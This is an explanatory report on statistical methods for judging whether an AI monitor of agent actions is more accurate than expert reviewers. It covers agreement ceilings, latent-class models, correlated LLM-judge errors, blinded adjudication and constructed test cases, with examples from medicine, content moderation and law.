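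More cases can't always make up for a small panel. A monitor that is right 90% of the time is better than these experts, but it would agree with the majority of a three-expert panel in only 85.1% of cases. This is below even the approximate ceiling, so the method would not certify the monitor however many cases the company collected. Comparing the monitor directly with a held-out expert could show the same advantage with about 700 cases. Failing the test of Xu and colleagues is therefore weak evidence against a monitor, especially when the panel has only three members.

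### Tests on images and sentences

Xu and colleagues first tried the method on tasks with known answers. They generated 100 images for each of two tasks, with 20 to 40 coloured shapes in each image, and asked ten crowd workers which colour or shape appeared most often. The workers were right 83.6% of the time on colours and 54.2% on shapes. Xu and colleagues also trained two image-recognition models per task, a strong one on 512 examples and a weak one on 128.

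The bounds held in every comparison. The strong model's lower bound rose above both upper bounds once the panel had more than four workers for colours and more than six for shapes. The weak colour model was only slightly better than the workers, and its lower bound stayed close to the approximate upper bound even with more than seven workers.

Both assumptions also held. On shapes, a worker's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 58.6% on images that another worker got right. When the workers' combined label was wrong, the strong model was right 89.5% of the time and the weak one 57.9%. The last two percentages come from few images, probably 19. Counting shapes is also a favourable case, because workers don't start with a wrong idea of what a pentagon is, and the models learned from generated answers rather than from the workers' labels.

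The method was then applied to published results on two language tasks whose true labels nobody knows. In one, a model decides whether a film review is positive or negative. In the other, known as natural language inference, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models date from 2018 to 2020 and are outdated, but their scores show how the method behaves.

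| Task | Cases and annotators per case | Approximate / strict ceiling | Model | Floor | Best confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 1,821 cases, 3 annotators | 0.939 / 0.960 | BERT-large (2019) | 0.949 | Below 0 |
| Sentiment | 1,821 cases, 3 annotators | 0.939 / 0.960 | StructBERT (2020) | 0.971 | 62% |
| Inference | 10,000 cases, 5 annotators | 0.879 / 0.904 | Pretrained transformer (2018) | 0.899 | 93% |
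| Inference | 10,000 cases, 5 annotators | 0.879 / 0.904 | SemBERT (2020) | 0.919 | 99.99% |

On a five-grade version of the sentiment task, no model reached either ceiling. The confidence scores all use the approximate ceiling. Using the strict ceiling would lower SemBERT's score from 99.99% to about 70%.

Xu and colleagues conclude that some of these models were superhuman, meaning more accurate than the average annotator. This conclusion depends on the assumption about the monitor, which nobody can check without true labels. There is some reason to doubt that assumption here, because the models learned from human labels and may have picked up the annotators' habits. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a few true labels to check the assumptions.

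### How a worse monitor can be certified

Suppose the correct labels for a fifth of the actions in a log depend on a clause that is easy to misread. Each of 25 experts independently mislabels these actions 60% of the time and labels the rest correctly 99% of the time, so their average accuracy is 87%. A monitor always misreads the clause but makes no other mistakes, so its accuracy is 80%.

Two experts agree in 52% of the cases that turn on the clause and in 98% of the others. Overall they agree in 88.8%, which gives a ceiling of 0.94 with or without self-agreement. Each expert misreads the clause 60% of the time, so the majority vote is wrong in about 85% of the cases that turn on it. The monitor therefore agrees with the majority in about 97% of all cases. Its floor of 0.97 is above the experts' ceiling, so it counts as better than the experts under this method, although it is seven percentage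 points less accurate.

In this example, the assumption about the experts holds but the assumption about the monitor fails. The monitor should be right in at least half of the cases that the majority gets wrong, but it is wrong in almost all of them. Collecting more data increases confidence in the wrong conclusion. With 10,000 cases, even the strict ceiling gives a confidence score of about 99%.

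Shared errors can also stop the method from certifying a monitor that should pass. In the old handbook example, the experts' 90.5% agreement makes the ceiling at least 0.951. The perfect monitor would fail because its floor is only 0.892. The less accurate monitor that copied the consensus would pass with a floor of 0.992.

When only 2% of actions are violations, a monitor that approves everything can be correctly certified as more accurate than the experts. If five experts each catch 90% of violations but mistakenly flag 5% of permitted actions, each is right about 95% of the time. The monitor is right 98% of the time, which would exceed both ceilings given enough cases. A company therefore also needs to know how often each reviewer misses a violation and how often each raises a false alarm.

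### Estimating each reviewer's errors

Latent-class methods try to estimate these rates directly. A case's true class, such as violation or permitted, is "latent" because nobody observes it. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the best-known version for errors in patients' records, and *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2020) gives a modern account of it. The model estimates how common each class is, how often each rater gives each label to cases of each class, and the probability that each case belongs to each class. A monitor can be one of the raters, and the model doesn't treat any rater's labels as the truth.

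The model assumes conditional independence. This means that once we know a case's true class, one rater's label tells us nothing more about another's. Let π be the share of actions that are violations. Suppose that rater *j* flags violations with probability *s_j* and permitted actions with probability *f_j*. Three raters then all flag an action with probability

π *s₁s₂s₃* + (1 − π) *f₁f₂f₃*.

Every other combination of three labels has a similar formula, and the method searches for the values that best fit the observed frequencies. Dawid and Skene used the EM algorithm, which first estimates each rater's error rates from an initial guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. It then uses those rates to update the probability that each case is a violation, giving reliable raters more weight. It repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

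A simplified version shows how accuracy can be inferred from agreement alone. Suppose that each rater is as accurate on violations as on permitted actions, and that raters' errors are independent. Define a rater's edge as twice the rater's accuracy, minus one, so that a coin-flipper has an edge of 0 and a perfect rater has an edge of 1. Then twice the agreement rate of two raters, minus one, equals the product of their edges.

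Now suppose that two experts agree with each other in 74.5% of cases and that a monitor agrees with each of them in 81.5%. The product of the experts' edges is 0.49, and the product of the monitor's edge with either expert's is 0.63. The square of the monitor's edge is therefore 0.63 × 0.63 / 0.49 = 0.81, so its edge is 0.9 and its accuracy is 95%. By the same reasoning, each expert is right 85% of the time. The company has learned that the monitor is 10 percentage points more accurate than either expert without knowing the right answer to any case.

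### When is there only one answer?

This calculation needs three raters. With two yes/no raters, the data provide three independent frequencies, but the full model has five unknowns (the share of violations and two error rates per rater), so many different sets of values fit equally well. With three raters, there are seven frequencies and seven unknowns. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) traces the general result to the mathematician Joseph Kruskal, who showed the conditions under which a table of three conditionally independent variables, unlike a two-way table, can arise in only one way.

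*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) gives a method that needs only two raters. Both raters judge cases from two populations with different rates of the condition, and the method assumes that each rater's error rates are the same in both populations. This gives six frequencies from which to estimate six unknowns. A company could do the same with one expert and one monitor, using logs from two departments with different rates of violation. But the cases would have to be equally hard in both departments, which is doubtful if, say, only one deals with contractors.

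Hui and Walter noted that comparing a new test with an imperfect standard exaggerates the new test's errors, and gave the example of scoring computer diagnosis against a physician. They tried their own method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in two populations. The method estimated that 2.7% of people had the disease in a school district and 71.7% in a sanatorium. It also estimated that Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and Tine missed 3.1%. Among 362 patients whose disease a laboratory culture had confirmed, Mantoux missed 3.0% and Tine missed 3.3%. The estimates are close to these rates, but they reverse the order of the two tests. The difference between the tests is well within the margin of error, so the method worked here but didn't show which test was better.

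Even when a solution counts as unique, swapping the names of the two classes and changing the error rates to match gives a second solution that fits just as well. Hui and Walter choose between the two by assuming that the standard test is better than chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the Dawid–Skene model to panels of language-model judges, chooses the solution that agrees better with the majority vote. Both choices are sensible, but they rest on assumptions that the data can't confirm.

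### Correlated errors look like accuracy

If raters share errors, conditional independence fails and the estimates can be badly wrong. In the handbook example, two experts agreed in 90.5% of cases, and a perfect monitor would agree with each of them in about 85%. The edge calculation then gives the experts an accuracy of 95% and the monitor 89%. Their true accuracies are 85% and 100%, so the method ranks them in the wrong order. The experts' shared errors increase their agreement, which raises their estimated accuracy. With three yes/no raters, the full model has as many unknowns as the data have frequencies, so it can fit the data perfectly even when its estimates are wrong.

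*Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives the formulas for three raters and concludes that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) explains that the model finds whichever division of the cases best accounts for the pattern of labels, which may not be the division between true and false. Under fairly general conditions, its estimated error rates are too low.

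One of Spencer's examples is a survey that asked 954 University of Maryland graduates, in three different ways, whether they had ever received a failing or near-failing grade. A latent-class model estimated that the first question missed 2.1% of the people who had, but the university's records showed that it missed 26.2%. People who forgot or hid a bad grade in one answer probably did so in the others too, and the model treated their consistent answers as accurate.

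In another example, three hearing tests had false-alarm rates of 40%, 36% and 54% when compared with a trusted examination, but the latent-class model estimated 13%, 13% and 31%. Underestimates this large would matter less if they affected every rater equally, but the model won't underestimate a monitor's error rate to the same degree if the monitor doesn't share the experts' errors.

Spencer also discusses an application closer to policy decisions. Gastwirth and Sinclair used the Hui–Walter method on 411 American burglary and car-theft trials in which researchers knew both the jury's verdict and how the judge would have decided. They estimated that juries acquitted 19.2% of guilty defendants, while judges would have acquitted 1.2%. They also estimated that judges would never have convicted an innocent defendant, but the standard error was 40 percentage points, so this estimate is almost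 uninformative. Misleading testimony could also deceive both judge and jury, since they hear the same evidence.

The model also doesn't specify whether "guilty" means that the defendant committed the crime or that the prosecution proved it. If a defendant committed the crime but the prosecution didn't prove it, the facts support a guilty verdict, but the rules of evidence require an acquittal. Similarly, a latent-class analysis of compliance labels might recover what the policy requires, or only what the reviewers usually think it requires.

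A simple comparison with expert labels is still not preferable to a latent-class model, which at least allows for the experts to be wrong. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found in simulations that wrongly assuming independence biased the results, but much less than treating an imperfect test as the truth did. How much a latent-class model helps depends on how many of their errors the experts share.

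### Do other language models count as independent raters?

A company short of experts could add more monitors to the panel. This would help if models from different developers made different mistakes, but recent measurements suggest they often make the same ones.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 sentence pairs from the inference task. The reference label for each pair was the majority vote of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. The models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with a predicted 94% for independent judges with the same individual error rates. Across four datasets, Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy, even when Kohli let them use the correct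 answers.

Kohli expresses the loss as an effective number of independent judges, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Some of the correlation may come from the reference labels, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree. When the nine models reject the answer of a narrow human majority, they may share either a mistake or a defensible reading.

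Better models still make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses in 400 cases with reference answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been, and together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different developers hardly helped, since their errors were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models.

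Mixing strong and weak models made their errors more independent. The errors of a frontier model and a small open one had a correlation of only 0.07, and a mixed panel of 11 models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. The panel's majority vote was still slightly less accurate than that of the three frontier models (91.5% versus 93.3%). For estimating error rates, though, a weaker rater that makes different mistakes may be more useful than another strong one that makes the same mistakes.

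Asking one model the same question several times produces labels that are even less independent. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found strong correlations between repeated answers for every model and prompt it examined. A latent-class model that ignored these correlations was biased and overconfident. The paper proposes a model with one extra parameter for the correlation, which corrects for counting repeated answers as separate evidence. Detecting a misreading that the model and the experts share still requires information from outside the panel.

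Statisticians have built more general models that allow for dependence between raters, but choosing one is hard because very different patterns of dependence can fit the same labels. A summary from the NIH, the US medical research agency, describes two papers by Albert and Dodd on this problem. The first found that error estimates depend on the assumed pattern, and that the data can almost never show which pattern is right. The second found that the assumed pattern barely affects the estimates if the true label is known for even a small percentage of cases. Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure the judges' accuracy and find their shared mistakes. For a policy, someone has to establish those labels without relying on the experts' shared reading of it.

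## Who is right when the monitor and the experts disagree?

One way to get better labels is adjudication, a further and more careful decision on cases where earlier decisions conflict. When labels are yes/no, a company that wants to know whether its monitor or an expert is more accurate needs to adjudicate only the cases where the two disagree. Exactly one of them is right in each of those cases. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the case doesn't affect the gap between them.

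### Counting wins

Suppose the monitor and an expert label 1,000 actions and differ on 150. Adjudicators side with the monitor in 95 of these cases and with the expert in 55. The monitor was right 40 more times, so its accuracy is 4 percentage points higher. The other 850 cases don't affect this gap, because the monitor and the expert gave them the same labels.

McNemar's test checks whether luck could explain such a lead. If the two were equally accurate, each would win about half of the disputes. With *b* wins for the monitor and *c* for the expert, the test statistic is

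*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*) = (95 − 55) / √150 ≈ 3.3.

Two equally accurate reviewers would produce a gap this large about once in 900 tests. The 95% confidence interval for the lead is about 1.6 to 6.4 points.

The test's power depends on the number of disputes. A monitor that wins 63% of disputes, as this one did, needs about 110 of them to have a four-in-five chance of showing a significant lead. Even winning five disputes out of five isn't significant at the usual 5% level. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* used the test on 37 patients to check whether an AI grader favoured diagnoses from an AI or from people. It found no sign of favouritism but noted that there were too few disagreements to rule it out.

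*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used adjudication to compare two models that choose the better of two responses: JEV, a cheap model that returns a decision without reasons, and GPT-6. Both matched the benchmark's labels on 92.5% of 1,500 pairs. In a subset of 400 pairs, they disagreed on 29, and a human adjudicator sided with GPT-6 on 17, JEV on 5 and neither on 7. GPT-6 therefore led by 12 pairs in 400, or 3 percentage points, although the benchmark's labels had shown a tie on the full set.

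Like the monitor that approved everything, this monitor could be more accurate than the expert and still miss more violations. If its 95 wins are all permitted actions that the expert wrongly flagged, and its 55 losses are all violations that it missed, it catches 55 fewer violations than the expert.

Adjudicators also make mistakes. Random mistakes pull the result towards an even split and make the lead look smaller than it is. If adjudicators are right in 85% of disputes and the result is 95–55, the true split is probably about 104–46, which is a lead of nearly 6 points. Mistakes that the adjudicators share with the expert are worse because they can reverse the result. Suppose 50 of the monitor's 95 wins are cases that the old handbook gets wrong. Adjudicators who learned from the same handbook would award those 50 to the expert. The result would be 45–105, and the monitor would seem to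 trail by 6 points.

### Why check cases where everyone agreed?

The disputed cases show which reviewer is more accurate, but not how accurate either one is. If both are right on all 850 agreed cases, the monitor's accuracy is 94.5% and the expert's is 90.5%. If both are wrong on 85 of them, the figures are 86% and 82%. To estimate how many of the shared labels are wrong, the adjudicators need to check a random sample of the agreed cases. If they check 100 and overturn 6, about 51 of the 850 shared labels are probably wrong, so the estimates become 89.4% for the monitor and 85.4% for the expert.

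Errors can be common even in cases where judges agree. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) used two AI judges to decide whether AI tutors had given in to students' mistakes. People then reviewed all 530 cases on which the judges disagreed and a random sample of 100 on which they agreed, and overturned the judges' shared verdict in 10 of those 100.

Medical researchers skip this step in discrepancy analysis, where they compare a new test with an imperfect older one and retest only the patients on whom the two differ. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that experts usually advise against this method because it gives biased estimates. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* cites it as an example of the bias that arises when researchers establish the truth for only some patients.

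In the example, the monitor agrees with the expert on 850 of 1,000 cases, so it scores 85% against the expert's labels. If the company adjudicates the 150 disputes and treats every agreed label as correct, the monitor's score cannot fall. Even adjudicators who tossed a coin would raise it to about 92.5%. They would not give the monitor a lead over the expert, because each would win about half of the disputes. This method therefore biases the monitor's accuracy figure but not its comparison with the expert.

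*Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infected joints, handled discrepancies cautiously. It investigated them with additional tests and reported the results, but did not use those results to recalculate the panel's accuracy.

### A sound procedure

The adjudicators should be better at applying the policy than the people whose labels they review. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a hierarchy meant to ensure this. The people who wrote the policy have the final say on what it means. Below them, specialists label and adjudicate a "golden set" of cases, which Pinterest uses to score its ordinary reviewers and its models. If the reviewers agree with each other but not with the golden set, Pinterest concludes that they share a misunderstanding of the policy. Pinterest can detect a misunderstanding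 this way only if the specialists don't share it.

If the experts in the comparison are already the company's best, nobody more senior is available to settle their disagreements with the monitor. The company can instead have a panel decide, with more time and more facts than the experts had, although a win for the monitor would not show that it could beat the panel.

Adjudicators shouldn't know which label came from the monitor, because they may trust or distrust machines, or want to protect a colleague. Writing style can reveal the source even when names are removed, so it is better to show the case with no labels at all. Including some cases on which the monitor and the experts agreed also stops adjudicators from assuming that every case is disputed. Li and colleagues mixed 20 control cases with the 163 that at least one model had supposedly got wrong, and showed the adjudicator neither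 the benchmark's labels nor the models' answers.

Each adjudicator should then decide alone and write down the clause that settles the case and the fact in the log that triggers it. Another person can check a reason like "Violates the rule on customer records, because the copy line contains an outside address and no approval is on file", but not one like "Feels risky".

The adjudicators should read the monitor's and the expert's reasons only after making their own decision. They need to read them because the monitor may have noticed an address that everyone else missed. But a well-written argument can also persuade people of something false, so the company should keep the decisions made before and after reading, and examine the cases where an adjudicator changed sides. *When Models Disagree* (2026) used this order with comments from the public. A person labelled 40 comments without seeing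 any model's answer. The person then saw four models' suggested labels and supporting quotations, and could keep the first label, choose one of the models' labels or write a new one.

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance? (2026)* shows what can happen without these precautions. Two adjudicators re-examined labels that language models had disputed. They worked separately at first, but they could already see the original label and the reasons two models gave for their answers. If the adjudicators still disagreed after a discussion, the final label came from a majority vote among the two adjudicators, the two models and the original label. When both models rejected a yes/no label and the adjudicators split, the models' answer always won by three votes to two, so the models helped decide whether they were right.

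Adjudicators also need the option to answer that the policy is unclear. Without it, they have to invent an answer for cases like the anonymised customer records, and the company will count that answer as a win for one side. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of content moderation with images and text, lets a case be "underdetermined" when the rules don't lead to a single outcome. Its adjudicators can also record an unresolved ambiguity if a policy statement has several incompatible readings. Unclear cases should count for neither side, but the company should report how many there were. It can also check whether the winner would change if all of them were counted for the losing side.

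*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how specialists at Pinterest re-examine widely viewed posts that a model repeatedly labels as violations. They decide whether each post reveals an ambiguity in the policy, a new kind of threat or a mistake by the model. The paper reports that the model's false alarms are rarely harmless posts and are usually close to violating the policy. Adjudicators are also most likely to disagree about these borderline cases.

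A second panel should repeat at least some of the work without seeing the first panel's decisions. Frequent differences between the panels would reveal random errors. The second panel should come from a different team if possible, to also catch misreadings that members of the same team might share.

### How often were the disputed labels wrong?

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used a similar procedure in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* to check four existing datasets that record whether a text is consistent with its source. They had a group of four language models relabel 160 cases from each dataset. Wherever the models' combined answer differed from the original label, two experts decided the case without seeing either label.

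| Dataset | Labels the models disputed | Labels the experts found wrong | Share of disputed labels that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (MNBM) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| Dialogue (BEGIN) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| Fact-checking (VitaminC) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| Paraphrases (PAWS) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

The models were wrong in slightly more than half of the disputes, but the original labels were wrong often enough to distort the scores. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83% when scored against the corrected labels. DeBERTa-v3, an older model trained on data from the same four datasets, fell from 76% to 73% and dropped from second place to eighth out of nine. It had probably learned some of the labelling errors.

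When the models were more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, the experts agreed with them over two-thirds of the time. A company with little time for adjudication could find many errors by starting with these cases. But it couldn't use them alone to compare the monitor with the experts, because they are the disagreements in which the monitor is most likely to be right.

There are reasons for caution about the corrected scores. Nahum and colleagues kept the original label wherever the models agreed with it, so mistakes that the models shared with the original annotators still count as correct answers. GPT-4 was also one of the four models that chose which labels to check. The experts were two of the paper's authors, and they agreed on only 75.7% of the cases they reviewed before discussing them, and on 93.2% afterward.

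*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) found similar rates on a smaller scale. The study rechecked 35 supposed errors by OpenAI's o3-mini and 31 by GPT-4o, and found that the annotators had been wrong in 10 of the o3-mini cases (28.6%) and 13 of the GPT-4o cases (41.9%). The paper warns against simply adding these cases to the models' scores, because nobody had checked the cases where the models and annotators agreed.

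Labels can be wrong much more often when several strong models reject them. Li and colleagues also examined labels for whether an answer was supported by the evidence provided. JEV and GPT-6 had both rejected the benchmark's label in 26 of the adjudicated cases, and in 24 of these the evidence didn't support the label. Measured against the adjudicator's labels, GPT-6 was right on 98.3% of the 240 answers in this part of the study. Only one member of the research team did the main adjudication, so a second panel would make the result more convincing.

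These studies show that many labels in public datasets are wrong, but the labelers were often not experts. A few studies have used professionals as adjudicators on tasks that resemble applying a policy.

In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), Ye, Tawfik and colleagues checked a benchmark in which a model computes medical scores from patients' notes using published rules. They had an AI system recompute the answers without seeing the originals. They then chose 50 of the cases where the old and new answers differed most. Physicians worked out these scores without seeing either answer, and could reply that the notes didn't contain enough information. Their answers matched the new ones in 37 cases (74%) and the old ones in 10 (20%).

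The newer AI system clearly did better here than GPT-4, which had extracted facts from the notes for the original benchmark, but this does not show that it did better than human experts. The 50 cases were also chosen to be extreme, and only one physician reviewed each. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that physicians can miscalculate or disagree, and that having several doctors label each case would have been better.

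Socrates, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied a closer parallel to a policy monitor in *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults*. They gave GPT-4o and senior medical students written criteria for deciding which drugs older patients should stop taking. For each of 626 prescriptions, both decided first whether any criterion was relevant to the drug, and then whether it applied to the patient. Two emergency physicians adjudicated the 126 prescriptions on which the model and the students differed at either step.

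At the first step, the physicians judged the model right in 80.1% of these cases and the students in 59.5%. The figures add up to more than 100%, probably because many of the disputes were only about the second step. The model was significantly better at finding a relevant rule (McNemar's test, *p* = 0.015). It did worse than the students at the second step, though the difference wasn't significant (*p* = 0.18). In one case, it recommended stopping a diuretic because the patient had a history of kidney disease. But the rule required abnormal levels of certain salts in the blood or a history of gout, and the model had no current measurements of those salts.

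This is a reason for a company to adjudicate the two steps separately. A monitor may be better than reviewers at noticing that the rule on customer records is relevant but worse at deciding whether an exception applies. The study can't show that the model was better than experts, since it compared the model with students. GPT-4o is also an old model, so its weakness at the second step may not apply to current monitors. Before the test, a panel of doctors and a pharmacist had cut the list from 180 criteria to 81, partly because some were hard to check against medical records.

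The strongest result for AI in this group comes from *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, which compared an AI system with graduate-level researchers at extracting data from medical studies. Judged against reference answers from blinded adjudication, the AI was right on 93.1% of data points and the researchers on 79.7%. The system also reran 12 published reviews, which involves deciding which studies meet each review's written criteria. It found 114 eligible studies, while the original reviews had 64, and two people checked every discrepancy. The rerun was partly meant to update the reviews, so some of the additional studies may have been too recent for the original reviews to include.

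Pinterest's content moderation results are less favourable to AI. The models did about as well as a single non-expert reviewer when measured against the specialists' golden set, but not as well as the specialists.

### Rewriting the policy during the test

Adjudication often reveals that the policy is the problem, and the obvious response is to rewrite it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a procedure for doing this. Policy experts label a small set of examples, and GPT-4 labels the same examples from the policy text, without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 to explain its choices and clarify any policy wording that caused confusion. They repeat the process until they are satisfied. OpenAI said that this cut the time to develop a policy from months to hours.

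According to The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4*, GPT-4 performed about as well as lightly trained moderators in OpenAI's tests. Well-trained moderators did better in every area tested, though often not by much. These results are mainly historical now, because current models are far more capable.

Researchers still use versions of the procedure. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) applies it to a codebook, a set of written rules for labelling text. It ranks the labels by how much several models disagree about them and directs the experts to the most disputed ones. Depending on the version, the experts edit changes that a model has proposed, answer questions about what a rule means, or label examples and explain their choices.

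Using disputed cases to clarify a policy is a good way to improve it, but it can bias the comparison if the company uses the same cases to compare the monitor with its experts. Suppose the adjudicators find that 30 of the 150 disputes have no answer under the current text, and split the other 120 evenly, 60 to the monitor and 60 to the expert. The company then clarifies the policy, and the new wording happens to match the monitor's reading of all 30 unclear cases. If the company now scores the old labels against the new text, the monitor wins 90–60. It leads by 3 points, with a *z* of about 2.4, although neither reviewer applied the original policy better. If the new wording had matched the expert's reading, the monitor would have trailed by 3 points.

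OpenAI's procedure usually settles disagreements in the experts' favor, because the experts rewrite the policy text until GPT-4 gives the answers they wanted. High agreement at the end shows that the text now explains those examples well enough for GPT-4 to follow, but not how the monitor would do on examples that nobody discussed.

Some rewrites only spell out what the policy already required, so they don't change the correct labels. But after a long discussion, people may struggle to remember whether the old text settled a case or they settled it themselves. So before anyone proposes new wording, the adjudicators should record whether each case is clear under the old text.

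The remedy is to freeze the policy text after the revision and then run the comparison on cases that played no part in it. Pinterest ties every label to a fixed version of the policy, which prevents the company from accidentally scoring a decision against rules that didn't exist at the time. The new cases should include enough examples of the clauses that changed, since those clauses caused the disputes.

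The monitor's instructions need the same treatment. Pinterest's engineers improve a model's prompt by repeatedly testing it against the golden set, so the final prompt may suit those cases better than new ones. Socrates and colleagues avoided this problem by developing their prompts on eight patients and testing the model on 92 others. Li and colleagues went further in their last experiment and fixed the whole protocol before running any model on two new sets of cases.

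The experts also need time to learn a revised policy. A monitor can follow it as soon as it is in the prompt, while human reviewers may go on applying the old version for weeks. In a test held during those weeks, the monitor may do better for this reason alone. That advantage is real, but it could disappear once the experts have learned the new version.

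## Can test cases be built whose right answer does not rest on expert opinion?

Adjudication can improve labels, but someone still has to decide each one. A company can avoid this by using constructed cases, in which a test writer chooses the verdict first and then invents facts that lead only to that verdict under the policy's text. The monitor and the experts receive the same file. As with the scoring rule in Hart's game, the text determines the verdict before anyone rules on the case.

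The test writer may well be an expert, but anyone can check each step from the facts to the verdict, so the answer does not rest on the writer's opinion. Constructed cases can therefore reveal mistakes that all the experts share.

### Two cases about customer records

Suppose a rule forbids sending customer records outside the company without the data-protection office's approval. The office approved sending the March customer file to an auditor, and the next day the agent sent the auditor the April file. The test writer specifies that the April file contains customers' names and orders, that the auditor works for another firm, and that the office's register lists every approval, with none for April. The agent therefore broke the rule. A hurried reviewer could easily miss this because the log contains a recent approval for the same recipient, but anyone who compares the two file names can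 see that the approval doesn't cover the transfer.

Small changes produce more cases. If the register does list the April file, the transfer complies. If it doesn't, but a sales manager wrote "fine by me", the transfer is a violation, and every reviewer who learned from the old handbook will get it wrong. A monitor that flagged this transfer would lose a point if those reviewers' answers were used as the key, but it gains one here.

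Now suppose the agent sent the April file, without approval, to the sales team of a firm that the company bought last week. Neither the rule's wording nor its purpose settles whether a new subsidiary is "outside the company". Customers entrusted their data to this company alone, but the company now owns the firm. A test writer who marks this transfer as a violation is only giving an opinion, and the experts' opinion may be better informed. The company could define subsidiaries as outside. That would settle the case, but the case would then test whether reviewers can follow the definition rather than how they cope without one.

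Test writers can also overlook an ambiguity. They can check for this by asking several people who have never worked with the experts to derive the verdict from the file, and dropping any case on which those people differ. The mix of cases also affects the result. A monitor can read thousands of log entries without getting tired, so a test that hides one forbidden address in each long log will favour the monitor. This is a real advantage if the company's logs look like that, but not if the test writer chose the format because the monitor does well on it.

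### A car accident in two states

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave GPT-5 a case that US federal judges had already decided in an experiment. In that experiment, reported in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2022), Klerman and Spamann gave 61 judges realistic materials and 50 minutes to decide a lawsuit over a fictitious car accident. The judges had to choose between Kansas and Nebraska law, which could determine whether the victim's damages were capped.

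Klerman and Spamann varied three things. The court sat in either Wyoming or South Dakota, the accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and the file made either the plaintiff or the defendant more sympathetic. Both parties lived in the state where the accident had not happened. Wyoming follows an old rule, *lex loci delicti*, under which the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota uses a standard, which asks which state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both parties lived. The correct answer therefore depends on where the court sits:

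| Court | Accident in | Both parties live in | Correct choice of law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas |
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas |

Each row has two versions of the parties, which makes eight versions of the case. GPT-5 chose the correct law every time in all eight, according to a detailed French account, *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*. The judges chose it slightly more than half the time. They matched GPT-5's perfect score in two of the Wyoming versions and did worse in the other six. Sympathy had no significant effect on the judges or GPT-5.

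Sud.ua's *GPT-5 здобув перемогу над суддями-людьми у юридичному протистоянні*, a Ukrainian legal news report, puts the judges at 52%. Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92%, o4-mini 79% and Llama 4 Maverick 75%. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout scored 50%, the score expected from random guessing.

### What does the 52% count?

Each judge decided one version of the case, so 52% means about 32 of the 61 judges chose the law Klerman and Spamann considered correct. It doesn't mean that a typical judge gets half of such cases wrong. With so few judges, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points.

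The figure combines two different tests. In Wyoming, the answer follows from the rule and the place of the accident, so this half of the experiment is a true constructed case. In South Dakota, someone has to weigh the two states' connections to the dispute. The parties' shared home is a strong candidate for the most significant connection, but the answer key depends on how two law professors read the standard.

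Judges could also score near 50% without guessing. A judge who always applied the law of the place of the accident would be right in every Wyoming version and wrong in every South Dakota one. Some of the judges apparently did this. *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023) reports that judges who were supposed to use the modern standard tended to decide as the old rule would. The design can't show why, because the Wyoming doctrine is a rule and also favours the law of the place of the accident. A judge who obeys clear rules would decide the Wyoming versions the same way as one who simply prefers that answer.

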